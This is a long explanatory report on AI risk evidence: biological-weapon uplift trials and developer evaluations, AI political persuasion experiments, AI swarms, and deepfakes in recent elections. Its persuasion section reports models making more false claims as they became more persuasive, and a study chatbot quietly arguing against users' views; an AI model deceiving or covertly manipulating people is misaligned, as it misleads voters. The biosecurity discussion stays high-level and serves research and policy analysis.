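Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because the people who planned badly might have failed in the lab anyway. Those who planned well may also have been more able. But the reanalysis shows that a lack of manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. Often the AI had given wrong advice, and the novice had followed it.

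AI developers can correct wrong advice by building better models, but text alone may never teach some manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential errors and cope much better with the badly written questions that novices tend to ask. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it is based on testing the models' advice, not on watching novices use it.

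The participants' tasks did not amount to building a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and didn't require anyone to combine them into a complete project. These conditions made the trial easier than a real attempt. However, participants couldn't study outside their sessions or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks, which made it harder in those respects. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable.

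### Is inexperience a barrier to rely on?

Sceptics, including Kapoor and Narayanan, argue that information alone doesn't make a biological weapon. One result fits this argument well: 73 of the 77 people with AI failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a well-equipped laboratory, ready supplies and no need for secrecy. Anyone trying to make a real weapon would first have to find a laboratory and supplies, and would have to avoid detection. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protective measures sufficient, even though Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens.

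Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and four SecureBio colleagues reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard. They point out that "tacit knowledge" covers any know-how an experiment needs, from basic technique to rare expertise, and argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only foundational skills. Their case is informed opinion drawn from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not a measurement.

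The Active Site trial gives some support to each side. Its organisers expected one task to be hard for beginners because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI completed it. Other tasks proved much harder than experts and a pilot had suggested, so professionals had both underestimated and overestimated what beginners could do. Nine of the 153 novices (6%) finished the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them using only the internet. Although that success rate is low, it is not reassuring if a large number of people might try. The tasks were simplified, however, so the trial cannot show what the rate would be for a real project.

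The sceptics have a stronger case about the effect of AI itself. If five people succeeded without AI and four with it, access to mid-2025 models didn't determine who succeeded. The case for a larger effect now depends on improvements since then. AISI's report offers tentative evidence of such an effect, as Transformer quotes a finding from AISI's internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models and more participants would provide much stronger evidence. At the old completion rates, the trial would need a large number of participants, so the organisers would also have to allow more time or choose tasks that more beginners can finish.

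Even a striking trial result would have to be converted into an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and experienced forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expect other obstacles, or a shortage of people who want to cause an outbreak, to offset much of the gain. Their forecasts moved noticeably closer together after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, and they had overestimated how many novices would finish.

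### Known agents and new ones

All the trials above concern work that trained people already know how to do. AI could also help someone design a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Companies assess these two risks separately because the people, skills and possible consequences differ. For known agents, the main concern is novices, because AI's help could let many more people attempt what only specialists can do today. For new agents, the likely users are experts or well-funded groups, and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence of how much AI would help them.

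Anthropic labels capabilities for making known weapons CB-1 and capabilities for making new ones CB-2. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The company said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for new weapons in August, so earlier and later judgements may rest on different standards.

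OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, makes a similar division between High and Critical. A model rated High could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the High rating and its safeguards to ChatGPT agent, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate sets of tests for the two levels, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models stayed at High. A High rating triggers safeguards, but it doesn't establish that a novice has succeeded with the model's help.

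Testing whether AI can help create new biological threats is inherently difficult. Evaluators can check answers about known biology against an answer key, but they can't confirm that a new pathogen design works unless somebody makes it, which would be dangerous. Evaluators therefore set harmless problems of similar difficulty, or ask experts to judge the model's ideas. They also keep many details secret, so outsiders can't check their reasoning.

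Anthropic's newest exercise relies heavily on such judgements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's November 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. It quotes results from teams that used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two open-ended scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

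The model appears to have saved the teams a lot of time, but graders considered their plans hard to carry out. The time savings are estimates, not a measured difference between teams with and without AI. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these documents, agrees with Anthropic that the model doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold. But he complains that the company hasn't explained what result would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

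*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a different approach, which it tried with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science asked a version without safeguards short, open questions, the way an attacker without specialised knowledge might start. They found it weak at combining known biological ideas into new threats, which agrees with Anthropic's finding about poor judgement of novelty. But this was a two-person pilot that simulated a beginner, and an expert who worked patiently with the model over weeks might get further.

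For some of the newer tests, nobody has decided what a worrying result would be. The research firm Sequitur measured how much of a multi-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could run by itself in simulation, using harmless stand-in organisms. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, so good performance there wouldn't carry over directly to a makeshift one. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have even an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

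### Biological design tools

Uplift trials with chatbots provide little evidence about biological design tools. These tools could in principle help a skilled user create something that no existing instructions describe, but they give a novice no guidance in the lab.

Evaluators can measure a design tool's accuracy by comparing its predictions with experimental results it hasn't seen, or by having a laboratory make the designs it proposes and test whether they work. One OpenAI evaluation uses the first method, with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis, and it can't have memorised the results because they weren't public. In another OpenAI test, a model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, and is scored separately on accuracy and originality.

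The second method gives stronger evidence. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general-purpose models bound to five targets. Binding to a chosen target is a common aim of drug research and a far narrower task than designing a pathogen, which has many interacting parts and has to survive, reproduce and spread.

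The result makes the distinction between chatbots and design tools less clear. Developers that have tested chatbots for biological knowledge may now have to test their design ability as well. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on the company's model for biological research, already combines tests of knowledge and biological prediction.

None of these accuracy tests measures risk on its own. MIT Technology Review reports that a drug-discovery model, redirected to design toxic molecules, generated 40,000 of them in six hours. These were only proposals on a computer, so the number, though alarming, doesn't show how many someone could make or whether the model gave an expert any advantage over existing methods. To estimate how much a design tool helps, researchers would have to give equally skilled specialists the same harmless design problem, let only some of them use the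 tool, and then make and test both groups' designs.

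## How far can AI persuasion change votes?

A ten-minute conversation with an AI model can shift people's stated political opinions more than a campaign advert does, and current models are more persuasive than champion debaters in text chats. But these results come from experiments that paid people to talk to the model. When researchers inserted political arguments into a chatbot that people were using for everyday tasks, eight weeks of exposure had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. AI persuasion could still matter in a very close race, but its effect depends heavily on how many voters have an openly persuasive conversation with a model.

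### Experiments on opinions and vote choice

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers collected about 77,000 responses from UK adults, who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Across the versions of the AI tested, agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

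A rise of 9.4 points doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 now agrees with it.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to real votes in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, participants chatted with a model that supported one of two leading candidates, and were asked whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew the AI would try to persuade them. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival.

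| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Extra share of people who said they would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

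Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions, so it overstates what one could do alone. Comparing the same people before and after the chat gives smaller effects of 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump and 5.0 for Carney. The Polish estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Trzaskowski from 4.5 to 14.4 points. The weaker American effect is plausible, since most US voters already had firm views on Trump and may have been harder to persuade.

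Lin and colleagues also found some sign that chatbots can raise turnout. Trump and Harris supporters who talked to a chatbot on their own side rated their likelihood of voting about 2.5 points higher afterwards. In Canada, they found no clear effect among either candidate's supporters as a whole. Many participants had already rated their likelihood at 100%, so it could not rise.

### Newer models against adverts and professionals

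Early in 2025, chatbots were about as persuasive as adverts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with campaign-style videos on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and found no consistent advantage for the AI.

Later models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people. In a direct comparison, a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points and a short advocacy video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advert. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault stopped the advert from playing, so the team adapted a figure from its earlier study. A chat also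 takes longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, so the results don't show that AI is more persuasive per minute.

Skilled human persuaders are a tougher comparison for AI than adverts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

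The AI's advantage appears to come largely from writing longer messages faster. When the team limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it only tied with the coached debaters, but real chatbots have no such limit. The experiments also covered only text, so they don't show how AI compares with door-to-door canvassers.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), UK adults chatted with a model about a real petition and could then sign it with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause.

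Experiments that measure only opinions may therefore miss AI's ability to get existing supporters to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and happens straight after the chat, whereas a voter may have to act on the conversation weeks later.

### Persistence and personal targeting

Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. PsyPost reports that about a third of the initial shift in Lin and colleagues' study lasted for weeks. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Any change that lasts a month after one short chat is remarkable, but effects measured minutes afterward overstate how much would remain when most voters cast their ballots.

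Microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor political arguments to each voter, added very little persuasion in these experiments, although many warnings about AI and elections concern it. Hackenburg et al. (2025) tried three ways of giving models information about participants, such as their existing opinions, age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Argyle et al. (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. Limits on campaigns' use of personal data may be worthwhile for privacy, but they would leave most of the measured effect in place.

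Argyle et al. found that interaction added little to AI's persuasiveness, while Hackenburg and colleagues found chats 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The second result comes from a much larger set of experiments.

### More persuasive systems made more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made in the 2025 experiments. An AI system with web search did most of the checking, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the more persuasive systems tended to make less accurate claims.

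The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive set-ups overall, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up.

The false claims seem more like a side effect of whatever made the systems persuasive than the cause. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If inaccuracy is a side effect, correcting the errors would leave voters better informed but wouldn't remove much of the systems' influence. A company that trained its model to persuade could also unintentionally make it less truthful.

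Nature Asia reports that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, suggests that gaps in what the models have learned could explain the imbalance.

Companies with the best models aren't the only ones with this ability. With extra training, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because Llama is an open-weight model, Meta couldn't have stopped a campaign from doing the same.

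### Why an experimental effect is not an election effect

An election differs from these experiments in at least three ways. Participants are paid to engage with the chatbot, but voters can ignore it or close the window. Voters also hear from the other side, which can answer the chatbot's arguments or attack its credibility. Attacking its credibility may work. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot persuades people less when they see it as politically biased. Finally, a small shift on an opinion scale usually doesn't change a person's vote.

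A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on exposure. Suppose that an election has a million voters, 5% of them talk to a persuasive chatbot, and 3% of those switch from candidate B to candidate A:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 1,500 votes

Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so the margin changes by 3,000 votes, or 0.3% of all votes. That is enough to reverse only a very close result. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

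| Invented scenario | Net votes moved | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of voters talk to the chatbot and 3% of them switch | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Only 0.5% talk to it | 150 | 300 |
| 5% talk to it, but only a third of the switches last until election day | 500 | 1,000 |
| B's campaign has an equally persuasive chatbot that reaches another 4% | 300 | 600 |

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of AI persuasion when exposure isn't guaranteed. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up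 naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, treated as a ballot question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

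A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary. The one-point shift has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden persuasion may not have changed any votes on such a proposal.

The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Exposure would have been even lower if the team hadn't added economic news and suggested topics partway through.

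But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of receiving at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on people who received a message because they were in the group:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about something else seems much weaker than a discussion devoted to it. Stronger or more frequent arguments might have worked better, but users would have been more likely to notice them. Even with this restraint, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

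Elections rarely come up in ordinary chatbot use either. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. With so many users, even 0.01% of conversations could involve many people, but most voters probably don't ask a chatbot how to vote.

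The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to swing opinion by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. It doesn't rule out other methods, since the team tested only one issue and didn't train a model specifically to persuade. Political campaigns can also start conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle and reportedly now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

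### The cost per persuaded voter

If a campaign has to recruit people to talk to its chatbot, recruitment adds to the cost of persuasion. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuasion by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person. They tried three ways of recruiting people and compared them with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
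|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with members of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chat through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat through a Meta advert with no payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, not someone who switches candidates. The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would work as well in the real world as in a paid experiment, but that an advert would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. They took the 1% figure from the most pessimistic of 12 experts they had surveyed.

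The median expert expected adverts to keep 14% of their initial effect. At that rate, a YouTube advert would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Nobody knows how much to discount a chatbot's initial effect, but Velez and colleagues' results make it hard to believe that the discount should be zero. Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones behind these estimates, which would lower the cost, though probably not enough to offset an 86% discount.

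Chatbot persuasion is also hard to scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering payment, only 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. The survey panel had around 110,000 active US users, enough to gain about 5,500 votes. Gains of this size could matter in a close contest, but a campaign can't ensure that everyone willing to talk to its chatbot lives where the race is closest.

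### Swarms and false consensus

A chatbot needs several minutes of a person's attention to persuade them, but fake social media accounts might influence people who only glance at a discussion, by changing what they think others believe. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in a 2026 policy article in *Science*, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, that AI could make this kind of deception much more effective. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision.

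They argue that people take an opinion more seriously when many apparently unconnected people hold it, partly because independent judgements are less likely to share the same mistake. A swarm could imitate that independence with thousands of accounts that differ in style and appear in different communities. People who mistook the accounts for a real majority might adjust their own views and then repeat the message to friends, who would have even less reason to suspect it.

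The evidence for each part of this argument varies widely.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI can change political opinions in conversation | Measured in experiments, mostly with paid participants |
| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented, but their appearance doesn't establish an effect on votes |
| One operator could run thousands of adaptable AI personas | Forecast from advances in systems of cooperating AI agents |
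| A false consensus created by AI would shift opinion across a population | Forecast from research on social influence |
| Growing distrust could lead people to accept postponed elections or rejected results | Forecast of an extreme case |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms recommend, moderate and make money from posts. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller online communities and relying more on trusted news outlets.

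The best historical test that Schroeder and colleagues cite gives little support to the larger fears. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human operators to run a large influence operation on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited the operation's speed and ability to adapt, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. AI could remove the labour limit, but the extra posts might still reach only the same small audience.

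The chatbot experiments measured people's own opinions and actions, not what they thought others believed, so they can't tell us how an artificial majority affects voting intentions. A direct test would expose some people to an artificial majority, then measure what they think others believe and whether their own voting intentions change.

Swarms could also do harm without changing anyone's mind about a candidate. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass politicians and journalists until some withdraw from public life. Some operators might welcome exposure, because voters who learn that a discussion was full of fake accounts may start to doubt the real people in it.

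## What did AI do in recent elections?

No public evidence shows that AI decided any of the elections described here. The biggest upset was in Romania, where a little-known candidate won the first round of the 2024 presidential vote, but investigators have tied little of his campaign to AI. AI-made material was far more common in the US midterms of 3 November 2026, but nobody has found a visible effect on the results.

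### Romania's annulled vote

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single digits in most polls, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence notes, and on 6 December the court annulled the election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

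The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a businessman who had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The judges relied on this material to find that the campaign had manipulated voters, denied the other candidates an equal chance and used undeclared money. They also referred to the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but gave no example of an AI-made video, image or account.

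Most of what the notes described can be done without generative AI. Paid influencers can record their own videos, and people can coordinate thousands of accounts through a messaging channel. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is AI in a broad sense, so the judges may have been thinking of how it spread the posts. Spreading posts this way is a different problem from using AI to fabricate evidence or argue with voters.

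It's also unclear who was behind all of it. The intelligence services suspected a foreign state, but the Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes, and nobody has established how many were due to TikTok, let alone to AI.

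### A fake withdrawal in Ireland

Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025 is a much clearer case of a deepfake. A few days before the vote, a Facebook video imitating a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Meta removed the video after several hours. The account that posted it posed as an RTÉ service, and by polling day the public still did not know who ran it.

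Connolly won with 63% of the valid vote, about 489,000 votes ahead of her nearest rival, so the video didn't keep her from the presidency. It may have lost her some votes, or gained her a few from people who were angry about it, but the result doesn't show which.

### The Talarico video

The best-documented foreign fake of the 2026 US midterms targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X and falsely accused him of sexual misconduct. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, describes the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake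 celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million views for one post.

The attribution is fairly strong because several independent research teams, including one at Graphika, a firm that studies social networks, traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake whistleblowers. The operation had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024. Meduza reports that researchers have linked it to Russian military intelligence, and that it has been accused of interfering in elections in Germany, Hungary and France.

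The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated the accusation, almost 24 hours after the video appeared. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, although the sources it cited didn't mention the accusation. In September, Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms.

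Brandt attributes the failure to a "data void", a subject on which no reliable information exists yet. Until journalists have checked a new accusation and published their findings, the only pages about it may be the ones the operation planted, and a chatbot that searches the web will draw on those. Search engines have had this problem for years, but they list pages whose origin the reader can judge, while a chatbot puts the same material into its own words. Brandt thinks this gives a false claim more authority than a social media post could. She also notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited without aiming at chatbots.

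NewsGuard's test recorded the tools' answers but did not measure how many voters asked the question. People would usually ask it only after hearing the rumour, so a chatbot's answer may have confirmed a suspicion more often than it created one. AI search summaries probably reach more people, because they appear without anyone choosing to consult a chatbot. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation, cited in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), about two in five voters had already received election information from an AI search summary.

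Talarico won the seat. As in Ireland, the fake failed to defeat its target, but nobody has measured whether it narrowed his lead.

### Celebrity deepfakes with few real viewers

Another set of videos used the faces of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. The videos appeared on X under the logos of real news organisations. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, warned about the videos in early September 2026 and attributed them to a Russian bot network called Matryoshka.

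In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes said that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Both are Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, and they cited a classified report they had received that week. They said Russia was using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in candidates and the elections as a whole. Meduza links their statement to the celebrity clips, but their published claim is about the wider campaign, and the public evidence about the clips comes from Bot Blocker. The intelligence agencies had found no proof that Russia had tried to hack election systems or campaign networks.

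The audience for these clips was probably much smaller than it looked. Meduza cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that posts by Russian bots on X could reach 200,000 views within an hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Views from a real audience would taper off gradually and come with some reactions, so these views were probably fake. The Talarico figures come from the same platform and may also be inflated, although Bloomberg's finding doesn't prove that they are.

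Russia wasn't the only source of these operations. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Meanwhile, states were getting less federal help against such operations, according to *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

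### AI-made campaign advertising

American campaigns paid to show voters a great deal of AI-made material. In *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (15 October 2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, put spending on 220 AI-made adverts at $137 million. The group had found less than $50,000 in spending on such adverts for the whole 2024 campaign.

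| Count published in 2026 | Adverts found | Spending | Republican share of spending | Adverts with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% | 31% |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million | 88% | 27% |

The September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The party and disclaimer figures for October come from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million, credited to the journalism institute Poynter, with 90% of the adverts coming from Republican-affiliated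 groups.

These sums mostly paid for airtime and online placement, not AI. *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy* (Hamrick, 2026) reports that the tracking firm AdImpact counted $11.2 billion in political advertising by late October. Even $187 million is less than 2% of that total.

The true number of AI-made adverts must be higher. The project's researchers find them by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals in the adverts they already track. This catches crude deepfakes, but co-director Michael Franz says in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that it misses less obvious uses. Adverts with disclaimers are also easier to find than unlabelled ones, so the real share with a disclaimer is probably below 27%. The party split could be off too if one side's adverts were more conspicuous, though only a very large error would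 reverse it.

Not every AI-made advert is deceptive. The count includes adverts that use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others are cartoonish. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes one in which Burt Jones, a Republican running for governor of Georgia, showed his opponent shovelling money into a furnace, which few viewers would mistake for news footage. But Axios also reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her adverts, a change viewers could easily have missed.

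Domestic adverts also targeted Talarico. One by his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech about God and gender. Months earlier, the group Citizens for Sanity had posted six adverts that mocked him with AI-generated content. In one, PolitiFact reports, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". The lie in the Russian video was more damaging, but the video appeared only two weeks before election day, on an account that X soon suspended. The domestic adverts came from an opponent and a political group that acted openly and had money to keep showing them.

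### Why the results reveal so little

Assessments after the midterms agree that AI didn't visibly change the outcome. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) found this for political adverts, and *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, found the same for foreign interference. US intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 election, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). Harvard's Ash Center considers it unclear whether that year's fakes had any real effect, including the robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary.

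These are reasonable judgements about large effects. They say little about small ones, because ordinary polling can't detect them. Suppose a pollster surveys *n* people before a fake appears and another *n* afterwards, and the candidate has about half the vote. The smallest change in the candidate's share that stands out from chance, at the usual 95% level, is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*)

With 1,000 people in each poll, this comes to 4.4 percentage points. In the previous section's invented example, 5% of voters talked to a persuasive chatbot and 3% of those switched, which changed the candidate's share by 0.15 points. To detect a change that small, each poll would need about 850,000 people, and the polls would still miss it half the time. Even polls of that size couldn't separate the effect of the fake from the effects of everything else that happened that week.

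Comparing races doesn't show whether AI adverts changed the results, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, and a bad year for a party affects its candidates with and without AI adverts. Republicans paid for most of the AI adverts and then lost heavily, but those losses don't establish that the adverts failed or backfired. Without his AI adverts, Paxton might have lost by more or by less.

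The existence of fakes is poor evidence that they influenced an election. Fakes now turn up in so many elections that finding some does little to show whether they had an effect. View counts are also weak evidence, because a view may come from a bot, someone in another state, or a voter who decided months ago.

Both points follow from the way evidence should change a belief:

*new odds* = *old odds* × (*chance of the evidence if fakes moved votes* ÷ *chance of the evidence if they didn't*)

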